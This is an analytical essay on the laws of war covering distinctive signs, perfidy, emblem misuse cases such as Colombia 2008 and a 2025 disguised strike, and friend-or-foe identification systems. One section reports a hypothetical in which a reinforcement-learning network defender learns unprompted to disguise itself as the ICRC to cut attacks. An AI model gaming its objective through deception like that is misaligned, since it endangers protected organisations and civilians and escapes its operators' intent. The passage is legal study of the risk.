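The treaties do not specify the distance from which the sign must be recognizable. Pfanner relates it to the range of the enemy's weapons, which makes sense, because a badge visible only within 20 metres does not help a rifleman deciding whether to fire at 300. Taken literally, though, the requirement is hardly compatible with ordinary tactics, since nearly all armies now fight in camouflage. If regular soldiers may do so, it would be unreasonable to insist that irregulars wear something conspicuous.

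Camouflage is still different from civilian clothing. It makes a soldier hard to find, but anyone who does find him can see that he is a soldier. A soldier in jeans and a jacket is easy to see but looks like a civilian, which puts civilians at risk of being mistaken for soldiers.

The Commentary extends the requirement to vehicles, so irregulars who drive what looks like a civilian car must put a distinctive sign on the car as well. Watts observes that Article 4 does not address vehicles, though the logic seems sound to him. A pilot overhead would have trouble seeing an armband worn inside a car.

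### Why the sign does not settle the matter

Pfanner concludes that wearing a uniform or sign cannot by itself establish whether a fighter has distinguished himself from civilians. That depends on the circumstances of each case, and two of his examples lead to opposite conclusions.

In Indonesia's Moluccas, religious groups fought each other between 1999 and 2001. Christian fighters wore red headbands, Muslims white and partisans of the Sultan yellow, while women and children hid in the mountains. The headbands were field signs in the old sense, but they also made it fairly clear who was fighting. At Tora Bora in Afghanistan, a television correspondent accompanied CIA operatives and 52 American special operations soldiers. He recalled no scarves, hats or other items that openly marked them as Americans. They had beards and wore local clothes. Their boots and weapons, among other things, gave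 them away close up, but were not recognizable at a distance.

### Regular soldiers without a uniform

The 1949 text sets the four conditions only for irregulars, so lawyers disagree about what happens to a regular soldier caught in civilian clothes.

On one view, a captured soldier is a prisoner of war because he belongs to the armed forces, whatever he was wearing. The Lieber Institute's *Russian Troops Out of Uniform and Prisoner of War Status* finds this "membership approach" in the US Defense Department's law of war manual and in the handbook for Army and Marine commanders. It also quotes the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who described regular forces' right to prisoner of war status as historically "absolute and unqualified". The wording and drafting history of the 1949 Geneva Convention support this view.

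*Combatant Privileges and Protections*, a second article from the same institute, takes the opposite position, that combatants who discard their uniforms and fight in civilian clothing lose prisoner-of-war status and their immunity from prosecution. Most of the case law supports this view. In *Quirin* (1942), the US Supreme Court treated German saboteurs who had landed from submarines as unlawful combatants. In the *Osman* case, two men who said they belonged to the Indonesian armed forces had neither uniforms nor identity papers when they were caught in Malaysia. The judges conceded in 1969 that the Convention did not say such men must be wearing a distinctive sign when captured, but refused them prisoner-of-war status anyway, because international law recognises the need to tell belligerents from peaceful inhabitants. An Israeli court reached the same result in 1974 for Egyptian soldiers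 who had carried out a mission in civilian clothes, and thought it illogical to demand a sign from irregulars but not from regulars.

The 2020 Commentary tries to take a middle position. It does not treat the four conditions as prerequisites for members of regular forces, but maintains that under customary law a combatant who fails to distinguish himself during military operations forfeits his status. Watts finds these two positions hard to reconcile. He also sees little sense in the penalty, because a soldier in enemy hands needs the Convention's protection whatever he was wearing. The captor could instead let him keep his status and prosecute him for the violation, for example as perfidy if he used the disguise to kill. This seems better because it keeps a penalty for abandoning the sign without giving captors a reason to look for faults in their prisoners' clothing.

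After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the US government denied prisoner-of-war status to captured Taliban soldiers as a group, and the Secretary of Defense cited their lack of uniforms and insignia. Pfanner allows that an individual soldier can forfeit the status, but he says that refusing it to a whole army on this ground misinterprets the Convention. There was no precedent for such a refusal in the Second World War. The Americans and their opponents in Afghanistan also generally seem to have been able to tell Taliban forces from civilians, at least until those forces broke up. If there is doubt about a captured fighter's status, Article 5 gives him the Convention's protection until a competent tribunal has decided it.

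### The exception of 1977

By the 1970s many wars were guerrilla wars, and states negotiated a looser rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 43 defines armed forces by their organisation, command and discipline. It covers both regulars and irregulars and omits the distinctive sign. The conference adopted the article unanimously.

The duty to be recognisable moved to Article 44, which requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing an attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, an armed fighter keeps his combatant status if he carries his weapon openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. If he does not, he loses the right to be a prisoner of war, but his captors must still give him equivalent protections, including at any trial.

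In the exceptional case, then, a fighter's weapon replaces the distinctive sign. It has one advantage as a mark, which is that he cannot fight without it. But it identifies him late, perhaps only moments before he shoots, and until then he may look like a civilian.

Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, South Korea and the United Kingdom thought the exception could leave the rule with little effect, so they declared that the exception could apply only in occupied territory or in the wars of national liberation that the Protocol covers. Another paragraph of Article 44 states that the Protocol is not meant to change the general practice of wearing uniform in regular units. In *Enemy controlled battlespace*, Macak and Schmitt (2018) reconsidered when the exception should apply, because so much fighting now takes place among civilians.

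### Why weaker forces drop the sign, and why states keep the rule

Pfanner writes that the side almost certain to lose has no interest in wearing uniforms or other signs. A resistance fighter who wears one in an occupied city is likely to be found at once. Israel's military manual concedes that for irregular forces, wearing a recognisable sign while carrying arms openly "may be suicidal".

The offer of prisoner-of-war status often cannot make up for this, because it helps only fighters who are captured. Suppose a fighter who wears the sign has a 60 per cent chance of capture, and captivity as a prisoner of war is a loss of 10 to him. Without the sign, his chance of capture falls to 10 per cent, but if captured he faces a trial and a loss of 50. His expected loss is 6 with the sign and 5 without it, so he will leave it off, even before counting the greater risk of being shot while wearing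 it.

Strong armies feel the same temptation when they fight small, hidden groups, as the soldiers at Tora Bora did. Some states have given captured fighters more protection than the treaties require. The United States gave prisoner-of-war status to Viet Cong fighters who did not necessarily meet all four conditions, and a 1995 US Navy handbook extended the same protection to illegal combatants who were carrying their arms openly when captured.

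The case for keeping the rule is that it protects civilians. Abraham Sofaer, legal adviser to the US State Department, argued in 1987 that fighters who hide among civilians should lose their claim to be treated as soldiers, because the law has to discourage them from putting civilians in "unconscionable jeopardy". If five people in a village of 500 are fighters and they wear a sign, a patrol can leave the other 495 alone. If they don't, each villager has a one in a hundred chance of being a fighter, and after an ambush or two, frightened soldiers may decide that this is enough to shoot. Even when some fighters break the rule, it gives others a reason to wear a sign, which still spares some civilians.

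The laws of war do not provide for prisoner-of-war status in civil wars, so rebels cannot gain it by wearing a distinctive sign. Those laws do not require rebels to wear one, and national law usually forbids them to wear military uniform. Many wear it anyway to recognise their comrades, keep discipline, and look like a proper army. In several Indonesian insurgencies of the 1950s and 1960s, the rebels' clothes carried no insignia, but the army told rebels from civilians by the different colour of their clothes.

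## The ban on false signs, and how it applies to software

Anyone with a white sheet and some red paint can make a red cross in a few minutes, and an armband or a cap is no harder to copy. The treaties do not require these marks to be difficult to forge. One practical reason is that a field hospital must be able to mark itself anywhere, and an enemy soldier must be able to recognise the mark without equipment. The laws of war instead prohibit abuse of the marks and make it punishable, so they depend on the penalty for a false mark outweighing the gain.

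### Perfidy, ruses and emblems

Article 23 of the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 prohibited treacherous killing and "improper use" of the flag of truce, the enemy's flag and uniform, and the badges of the Geneva Convention, but it did not explain which uses were improper. Three articles of a later treaty, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, are more precise.

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the laws of war entitle him to protection or oblige him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian, and wearing the uniform of the United Nations or a neutral state. It allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

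Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems, even if no one is harmed. Article 39 prohibits fighters from ever using the flags or uniforms of neutral states in an armed conflict. They also may not use the enemy's during an attack, or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". The article does not change the older rules on spying and on flags at sea.

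A platoon that wants to draw an enemy patrol into range could put a dummy tank on a ridge and open fire when the patrol comes to destroy it. This is a ruse, because the patrol misjudged the danger but had no legal reason to think the tank was harmless. If the platoon instead parks an ambulance marked with a red cross by the road and shoots from inside it, it commits perfidy, because the patrol approached a vehicle that the law forbade it to attack. After the Second World War, an American court tried a German soldier, Heinz Hagendorf, for firing at American soldiers from a marked ambulance. The official report on the trial, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, an online collection of war crimes law, found it hard to conceive of "a more flagrant misuse".

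A patrol that survives an attack from an ambulance will be more suspicious of other ambulances, which can endanger people the law protects, whereas the suspicion of tanks that a dummy tank creates harms none of them. Suspicion can put protected people at risk even without a proven abuse. In the first years of the First World War, the German Admiralty respected enemy hospital ships, but it later came to believe that they were carrying out military tasks. The U-boat commander Helmut Patzig torpedoed the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* against orders, apparently expecting to find American airmen on board.

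The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to kill or wound treacherously in civil wars and wars between states. The statute also makes it a separate crime to misuse a protective emblem if this causes death or serious injury. It does not cover capture by perfidy. The Lieber Institute's *Israeli Hostage Rescue Mission and Perfidy* (2024) notes that the United States and Israel do not accept the ban on perfidious capture as binding on all states, though the ICRC does.

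Pfanner finds no duty in the laws of war to wear a uniform, and holds that a soldier in civilian clothes acts illegally only if he commits perfidy. On this view, a soldier may drive to headquarters in jeans, but he breaks the law if he uses them to get close to an enemy and shoot him. At least one German jurist considers the duty to wear a uniform self-evident.

### Enemy uniforms and the Skorzeny trial

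In October 1944 Hitler ordered Colonel Otto Skorzeny to form a special force for the coming Ardennes offensive. Its men were to pass through the American lines in American uniform and seize three bridges over the river Maas. They practised English, American mannerisms, and the use of American vehicles and weapons. Most of their uniforms came from captured stores, but two officers ordered some to be stripped from prisoners of war.

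The German armour failed to break through, and on 18 December Skorzeny gave up the plan and offered his brigade as ordinary infantry. In 1947 an American military court tried him and nine of his officers. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Otto Skorzeny and Others* (1949), the main charge was that they had entered combat in American uniforms and treacherously killed American soldiers.

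Several witnesses had seen members of the brigade in operational areas wearing American uniform with German parachute overalls. But according to the ICRC's summary, *United States Military Court in Germany, Trial of Skorzeny and Others*, the evidence included only two cases of fighting in American uniform. An American lieutenant testified that his opponents around 20 December had worn it, though the men he captured said they belonged to other German units. One of the accused stated that he and some of his men had carried out a reconnaissance mission in American uniform during the attack on Malmedy. The court acquitted all ten officers on all charges.

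Armies at the time read the Hague rule as distinguishing between wearing an enemy uniform and fighting in it. EUCMH (2022), a review of the case, quotes the US Army's 1940 manual, which accepted enemy uniforms as a ruse but required soldiers to discard them before opening fire. On that reading, Skorzeny's men could lawfully wear American uniforms to get past American sentries.

This kind of deception is usually not perfidy. A sentry lets a man in his own army's uniform pass because he takes him for a comrade, and the laws of war do not forbid shooting at one's comrades. The uniform serves as a field sign here, so someone who fakes it claims friendship, whereas someone who fakes a red cross claims legal protection. Article 39 now covers the case separately and is stricter than the 1940 manual. Crossing the lines in enemy uniform to seize a bridge would seem to "favour" a military operation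 even if nobody fired a shot, so Skorzeny's original plan would probably be unlawful for a state bound by Protocol I.

### The red cross bib in Colombia, 2008

On 2 July 2008, Colombian soldiers and intelligence agents posed as an international humanitarian mission and persuaded FARC guerrillas to hand over 15 hostages, including the former presidential candidate Ingrid Betancourt. They flew to the meeting in a white and orange helicopter, and one of them wore a bib with a red cross and the French words for "International Committee Geneva".

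Two weeks later President Álvaro Uribe admitted this, after CNN reported on photographs from a confidential military source. The ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* reprints the CNN story. Uribe said the officer had seen a large number of guerrillas as the helicopter was about to land, feared for his life and put the bib on over his jacket. But the source told CNN that the photographs were taken before take-off, and a video that became public on 4 August supported this. Human Rights Watch (2008) described a soldier wearing the emblem while the team took pictures of one another outside the helicopter, before the operation started, and called for an independent investigation. Swissinfo's *ICRC "deplores" improper use of emblem* reports that the ICRC then referred to an apparently "deliberate misuse". Uribe apologised to the ICRC but indicated that the officer would face no official punishment.

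Protocol I did not apply directly, because it covers wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, but the rules for civil wars also prohibit misuse of the emblem. Wearing the bib broke those rules, whatever the officer's motive. It is less clear whether the operation as a whole was perfidious. Dehn points out in *Permissible Perfidy?* that the team posed as aid workers and journalists, whom the laws of war protect, and captured two guerrillas, including the commander responsible for the hostages. The capture would make the operation prohibited perfidy on the ICRC's view but not on the American one. If the team had freed the hostages and let the two guerrillas go, the ban on perfidy would not have applied on either view, because the team would not have killed, injured or captured an adversary.

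Dehn describes the world's reaction to the rescue as universally positive, even among humanitarian organisations. Later objections concerned the use of the red cross emblem. The guerrillas had learned that a visitor in a red cross bib might be a soldier, so they might mistake a real aid worker for one.

### A disguised aircraft in the Caribbean, 2025

On 2 September 2025 a US aircraft attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The attack killed 11 people, two of them in a second strike after they climbed onto the wreck. In January 2026 Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, citing officials briefed on the attack, that the aircraft had no military markings and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. The plane flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it, and the boat turned back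 towards Venezuela. Meanwhile the plane's transponder, a radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, was transmitting a military tail number.

The administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Several experts told the reporters that, if so, the disguise was a war crime. Steven Lepper, a retired general and former senior lawyer in the US Air Force, argued that it would be perfidy if the paint had tricked the people on the boat into not realising that they should flee or surrender. Todd Huntley, a retired Navy lawyer, did not think the transponder solved the problem, and other experts noted that the boat probably had no equipment to receive its signal. Huntley said such a plane could have lawful uses, such as a hostage rescue in which it carried weapons only for self-defence. The Pentagon responded that all its aircraft undergo legal review.

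The argument that this was not perfidy rests mainly on intent. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, argues that civilian paint alone does not make an attack perfidious, because the attacker must also mean to betray the trust the paint creates. A crew that wanted to pass as civilian would hardly broadcast a military identity that Venezuelan forces or smugglers with scanners might pick up. The post also cites an earlier *New York Times* report that the people on the boat had noticed a military aircraft stalking them, which would mean they were not deceived. Even if they thought the plane was civilian, they may have assumed it belonged to the smugglers, and the laws of war would not necessarily protect such a plane.

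An analysis by Just Security, a law and policy site, also rejects the charge of perfidy but is far more critical of the attack. It argues that there was no armed conflict, because the cartels were not organised armed groups in the legal sense and the violence was not intense enough. On this view, the perfidy rule did not apply, but neither did any right to kill enemy fighters, so the strikes violated the right to life and may have been murder. Even in an armed conflict, Just Security would doubt that US forces had the intent that perfidy requires, because they could attack these boats without risk and had little to gain from a disguise. It adds that the ban arguably covers only attacks meant to kill or wound people, and the target may have been the drugs.

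The evidence about intent is mixed. The transponder suggests the planners were not hiding the plane from everyone, but the boat could not receive its signal, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted the crew to believe. The boat's turn is better evidence that the crew was not reassured, though people may turn away from any strange aircraft without expecting a missile. The two survivors later appeared to wave at the plane, which suggests they may not have known it had attacked them. The argument that the target was the cargo is hard to apply to the second strike. Settling the question would require knowing why the planners chose this aircraft, and the aircraft is classified.

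The purpose of the disguise is harder to dispute in a January 2024 raid on a hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. Dawn reports that Israeli special forces dressed as civilians and medical staff entered the hospital and killed three Palestinian men. The law professor Aurel Sari considers this a violation of the ban on perfidy. Israel described one of the men as a Hamas fighter and linked the other two to Islamic Jihad, but that does not refute the charge, because the ban protects enemy fighters.

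### Why abusers are seldom caught and punished

Victims of successful perfidy are usually dead or captured, so others have to expose it. In Colombia the photographs came from a military source, and in the Caribbean case US officials disclosed the information four months after everyone on the boat had died. If people on the perpetrators' own side had kept quiet, the bib and the paint might never have become public. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) links the reported disguise to weakened safeguards inside the US military. According to Savage and colleagues, the administration had excluded many military lawyers from the planning.

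Punishment depends heavily on who holds the suspect. Hagendorf and Skorzeny stood trial because their enemy had won the war, and even then the court acquitted Skorzeny. The Colombian officer answered to his own government, which had just recovered 15 hostages. The mark he used took almost no effort to make and helped free them, and he received almost no penalty.

The definition of perfidy also makes convictions difficult. *Law-of-War Perfidy*, an article in the *Military Law Review*, argues that states turned a commonly understood word for betrayal into a narrow technical term. The narrower definition may help courts enforce the ban, but the ban lost much of its original purpose. In the debate about the aircraft, for example, the lawyers hardly disputed the plane's civilian appearance and argued instead about intent, the intended target and whether a war existed.

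Fear of prosecution is therefore probably not the main reason soldiers respect the red cross. A better explanation is that armies want the enemy to spare their own wounded. That gives them a reason not to abuse the emblem, but a weak one for anyone who does not expect to need its protection later.

### Does an AI agent need a sign?

Protocol I places the duty to be distinguishable on combatants, who are people in the armed forces with a right to fight. Rifles and programs have no such right, and neither do autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that this definition covers the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The article argues that the principle of distinction (the duty to tell lawful from unlawful targets) regulates how people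 use weapons, not the weapons themselves. On this reading, a soldier who launches a software agent may have to wear a sign, but the agent would not.

The rules for aircraft show that the law can require a mark on a machine. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923, which never became binding, allowed only military aircraft to carry out attacks and required them to bear military marks. A more recent expert manual, quoted by Just Security, defines a military aircraft as one that the armed forces operate, that bears their markings, that one of their members commands, and that a crew under military discipline controls, mans or preprograms. The word "preprogrammed" allows for aircraft without a pilot, so a drone flown by software needs markings on its body to meet this definition.

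The US Defense Department's manual is looser. It treats an aircraft as military if the state designates it so, and it allows that markings may be unnecessary, for example when only one state's aircraft are flying. But the 1976 Air Force pamphlet it cites for this point also requires markings during combat.

The reason for marking aircraft applies only partly to software. An observer on the ground can see an aircraft and may have to decide whether it is military, but a program has no visible exterior to mark. Similarly, a human cyber operator in the armed forces is a combatant whose uniform may help an enemy who raids his office, but nobody at the other end of the network can see it. Any mark for an agent would therefore have to travel with its messages.

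Such a mark could still serve the purpose of the distinctive sign, because defenders who could recognise military agents would have less reason to treat civilian software on the same network as hostile. However, an agent's operator would have an even stronger incentive than a guerrilla to leave the mark off. A soldier in uniform can still hide or take cover, but a defender could program a network to block every marked message automatically. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an unmarked agent might have come from anyone.

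The ban on false signs applies to software more directly than the duty to wear a sign does. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, includes a rule on perfidy. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a cyber operation breaks the ban only if it meets the usual definition of perfidy and causes death or injury, or capture on the broader view.

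It would be perfidy for an attacker to send a false radar signal that identifies an approaching bomber as a medical flight, if the bomber then kills the gunners who held their fire. Using a message from an invented hospital to break into the gunners' computers and wipe them would not be prohibited perfidy, because the Tallinn Manual does not extend the rule to damage to property. The attacker might still break Article 38 if the message bore a red cross.

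### An agent that learns to pose as the Red Cross

So far the deceivers have been people who knew what the mark meant. Kwik and Wiese (2025), in the Lieber Institute article *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, consider an AI agent that adopts a false emblem without anyone asking it to. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the laws of war.) They reason through a scenario and do not report an actual case.

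The agent in their scenario defends a military network. Its developers have trained it to minimise the number of successful attacks, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring it closer to a goal. The agent might learn from past data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, or from online text that the ICRC has protected status. It also has tools for deception, because defenders commonly set up decoys that imitate other people's systems. If disguising the network as the ICRC's would reduce attacks, the agent has an incentive to do it, even though nobody programmed it to.

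Kwik and Wiese think that agents could already carry this out. How likely an agent is to do so would depend on what it can learn from. An agent trained only on a simulated network would discover the trick only if the simulated attackers spare the ICRC, whereas one that reads the internet could work it out from a description of the law. The disguise would work only against opponents who obey the law, so it would exploit their restraint. Kwik and Wiese observe that people accepted limits on deception because unlimited treachery would leave everyone worse off in the long run, but an agent rewarded for fewer attacks this week has no reason to consider the long run.

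Whether the operators intended or foresaw the disguise matters for perfidy. But Kwik and Wiese argue that the ban on misusing the red cross is absolute, and they cite a leading commentary according to which any improper use is a breach even if nobody is deceived. On this reading, the state would be in breach even though its software had worked out the disguise by itself.

The wording of Article 38 supports them on the red cross but is less clear about some other marks. It prohibits "improper use" of the emblems that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for, but only deliberate misuse of others, including the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property. So if an agent disguised a military server as a museum's and no person had chosen the disguise, its state might not be in breach.

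What counts as a sign online is also uncertain. The drafters had physical objects in mind, such as flags and armbands. A fake website with a red cross on it is a fairly clear case, but Kwik and Wiese regard it as unsettled whether a domain name, an internet address or metadata (the descriptive data attached to a file or message) can be an "indicator" in the legal sense. A disguise can consist entirely of such things. An agent that registers a domain name resembling the ICRC's and copies the technical profile of its servers may fool an attacker's scanning software without displaying any emblem.

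Kwik and Wiese consider it permissible for the agent to pose as a civilian company instead, as long as it only defends. A disguise that merely deflects attacks is closer to camouflage than to perfidy. Such a disguise still puts civilians at risk, because attackers who have encountered several disguised military networks may start to attack real companies.

Lawyers disagree about whether an agent may pose as an enemy network. Under the narrow view, fighters are barred from using enemy signs only when supporting an attack, so a purely defensive agent could use them. Under the broader view, they also may not use enemy signs to shield or protect military operations, which a defensive agent would be doing. The text of Article 39 favours the broader view, at least for states bound by the Protocol.

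The agent may also deceive a machine, since attackers are likely to use AI too. Kwik and Wiese think the ban on misusing emblems still applies in that case, because the misuse is itself the violation. Perfidy may be different, because it involves "inviting the confidence of an adversary", and some lawyers argue that only a human can have confidence in anything.

That reading could have serious effects outside computer networks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* maintains that machines can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons as surrender. Suppose a soldier raises his hands in front of an armed robot, waits for it to hold its fire, and then shoots the troops behind it. If only humans can be victims of perfidy, he has arguably committed none, because he deceived only the robot. Armies would then have a reason to build robots that ignore surrender, and soldiers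 who surrendered sincerely would die as a result. It seems better to hold that he betrayed the confidence of the people who rely on the robot.

Kwik and Wiese propose that human trainers teach the agent which domains, signs and internet addresses it must never imitate. They concede this is technically difficult, partly because the agent has so many possible actions. They also want protected organisations to adopt signed digital emblems, which an agent would be very unlikely to forge.

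States could also catch the problem early through Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires them to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon or method of warfare, whether its use would be unlawful. It is debatable whether this duty covers a purely defensive agent, but a state could test one anyway by placing it in a simulated network where attackers spare the ICRC and watching what it does. Testing would be more useful than prosecuting someone afterwards, because there may be no person who chose the false sign.

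## Friend-or-foe identification in combat, 1940 to 2026

By the start of the Second World War, aircraft flew too high and too fast for people on the ground to read their markings reliably. Radar could detect them from far away, but friendly and enemy aircraft produced the same blip. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, British controllers mistook their own aircraft for a German raid, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing one of the pilots. The incident became known as the Battle of Barking Creek.

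Britain's remedy was a mark that radar could detect. In friend-or-foe identification (IFF), an interrogator sends an electronic query to a craft, and a transponder on that craft replies. A correct reply counts as proof that the craft is friendly.

### From a longer blip to an encrypted reply

The first British identification set, which the air force tested in 1939, amplified the radar's pulse and sent it back, making the aircraft's blip longer. It needed repeated adjustment in flight, and in the field it worked correctly only about half the time. An improved version, Mark II, came into wide use in late 1940. But new radars kept appearing on new frequencies, and crews could never be sure that their set would respond to the radar below them. Mark III, the Allied standard from 1943, used a separate frequency for identification, so a single set could work alongside every radar.

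These early sets had at most a handful of fixed replies. An enemy who captured one or built a copy could use it, much as he could wear a captured coat. The sets also replied to anyone who sent the right signal. Late in the war, British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos that triggered the transponders in German aircraft and showed where the replies came from. Like a distinctive sign worn by a guerrilla, the transponders made the German crews easier to attack.

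NATO adopted the Mark X identification system in the early 1950s, and engineers later added selectable codes to it. The interrogator can send signals in several modes, and the aircraft replies with a number. The Mode 1 number has two digits, with 32 possible values, and indicates the mission. The Mode 2 number has four digits, with 4,096 possible values, and identifies the unit. Mode 3 also has 4,096 values, and civil aviation shares it so that air traffic controllers can tell aircraft apart. Commanders can change the military codes every day, like a field word, but an enemy with a suitable receiver can pick up the day's code and repeat it.

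Mode 4, part of the Mark XII system that slowly replaced Mark X in the 1970s, added encryption. The interrogator and the transponder hold the same secret key, which the interrogator uses to produce a question that changes each time. The transponder ignores any question that was not produced with the key. If the question is valid, the transponder uses it and the key to calculate how long to wait before sending back three pulses. The interrogator does the same calculation to check whether the pulses arrived at the right moment. If there are 16 possible delays, an enemy who guesses will be right about once in 16 tries, but will get five in a row right only about once in a million.

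This is a form of challenge and response, but both sides share one key instead of using a private and a public one. An enemy could no longer benefit from recording the previous day's replies, and he could not invent a question to make an aircraft reveal itself. He could still record a genuine question and replay it, a danger the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1993. Mode 5, which the United States and its allies have since introduced, uses stronger encryption and ties each exchange to the time of day, so an old question soon stops working. A Mode 5 transponder can also report the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

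### Captured sets and relayed questions

Encryption does not help if the enemy captures a working set that holds the current shared key. Crews can protect the key by erasing it before they abandon their equipment, and the force can change it often. If the key changes every midnight, a set captured at noon is useful to the enemy for at most twelve hours. Changing the key every hour would shorten that time, but each change is another chance for a friendly unit to miss the new key and stop replying.

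An attacker needs no key if they can relay the challenge to a genuine friend of the challenger and send back the answer. Security engineers often tell a story in which Cuban pilots fooled South African air defences this way during the war in Angola, by relaying the challenges to South African bombers that were in the air at the time. The story rests on hearsay, so it is better evidence that engineers take relay attacks seriously than that such attacks have worked in combat.

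Timing checks can catch many relays because radio signals travel at a known speed, about 300 metres per microsecond (a millionth of a second). Suppose a hostile aircraft 30 kilometres from a ship relays the ship's question to a friend 50 kilometres further out in the same direction, then relays the answer back. A direct exchange between the ship and the hostile aircraft would take about 200 microseconds, but the relayed exchange takes about 533. The reply therefore seems to come from 80 kilometres away, while the ship's radar shows the aircraft at 30. If the reply also contains a Mode 5 position, that position will be the friend's and will not match the radar either.

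The ship has to know how long a genuine transponder waits before replying, and each microsecond of uncertainty about that delay adds 150 metres of uncertainty to the distance. A relay through a friend 300 metres beyond the intruder would add two microseconds, which might pass as normal error. A timing check only sets a limit on how far away the holder of the key can be. It cannot show that the key is in the aircraft on the radar screen, and it cannot detect an intruder who answers from a captured set.

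### What a missing reply means

This work aimed to make replies hard to fake, and it did much less to explain why a craft might not reply. Suppose 100 aircraft approach a ship, 95 friendly and 5 hostile, and 4 per cent of the friendly sets fail to reply. On average 3.8 friends and all 5 enemies are silent, so if the crew fired at every silent aircraft, about 43 per cent of its targets would be friendly.

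The proportion changes a great deal with the circumstances, even if the transponders are just as reliable:

| Situation | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Silent civilians | Hostile share of silent aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 friends and 5 enemies | 3.8 | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| The same, plus 10 civilian aircraft | 3.8 | 5 | 10 | 27% |
| 50 friends and 50 enemies | 2 | 50 | 0 | 96% |
| 95 friends and 5 enemies, with a broken interrogator | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% |

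During a heavy attack, a crew may think it is in the third situation when it is actually in the fourth because its own interrogator has failed without its knowledge.

Replies are much more informative than silence, which does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. In the first situation, about 91 aircraft answer correctly, and all of them are friends if no enemy can fake a reply. Even if one of the five enemies has a working captured set, only about 1 per cent of the aircraft that answer are hostile, so a valid reply can support identifying an aircraft as a friend.

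Civilian aircraft have no military keys, so they never reply to an encrypted query. Airliners normally reply to civilian queries, but this may not protect them. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, although the airliner's transponder was sending an ordinary civilian code.

### The 1991 Gulf War

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, about 24 per cent of those killed in combat, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The share was so high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. If they had killed ten times as many, those 35 deaths would have been about 3 per cent of the total.

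Most of the 35 were in ground vehicles, which had no equivalent of the IFF sets in aircraft. Coalition crews painted an inverted V on their vehicles and fixed bright panels to them, but a gunner looking through a thermal sight at long range often could not make these out.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft were working for Operation Provide Comfort, an international mission to protect the Kurds. The US Congress later asked its audit office, the GAO, to examine the military investigations, and the GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes what happened.

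The fighters were supposed to search the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it. Nobody had told their pilots that two Black Hawk helicopters were already there, so they had little reason to expect friendly aircraft when two unknown helicopters appeared on radar. They sent electronic identification queries but did not get a positive or consistent reply. They twice reported the contacts to an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew was responsible for controlling the area. The crew knew about the Black Hawks but did not mention them. The helicopter pilots could not hear these exchanges because they were using a different radio frequency.

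The F-15 pilots then tried to identify the helicopters by eye, as their orders required. Each made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on small wings, and the lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds, which carry weapons in the same place. His wingman could not positively identify the helicopters but did not say so when the lead pilot asked him to confirm. Each pilot then fired one missile.

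No one has satisfactorily explained why the fighters received no reply from the helicopters. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* notes that the helicopters were sending the wrong Mode 1 code for the no-fly zone but the correct Mode 2 codes. The AWACS controllers had not told the helicopter pilots about the error. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the wrong code for the missing reply. GAO found this conclusion mistaken because, with the settings the fighter pilots described, some of their queries should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. A later Air Force analysis could not explain the missing reply either.

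Haste made the ambiguity more dangerous. Operation officials told GAO that the helicopters had posed no threat to the fighters and that the rules were meant to slow such encounters down. The pilots should have reported to a command team aboard the AWACS, which had authority to stop them. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that team when it told them to break off another interception.

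The board attributed the deaths to a chain of failures by several organisations. One AWACS officer was court-martialled and acquitted, and the Air Force later barred both pilots from flying duties for three years. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders had added helicopter flight times to the daily flying orders. This change was easy to make and probably valuable, because a pilot who knows that friendly helicopters are in the area has much more reason to doubt that an aircraft is hostile when it doesn't reply.

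### A Tornado and a Patriot battery, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The computer based this classification on the object's flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They had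 about one minute to decide.

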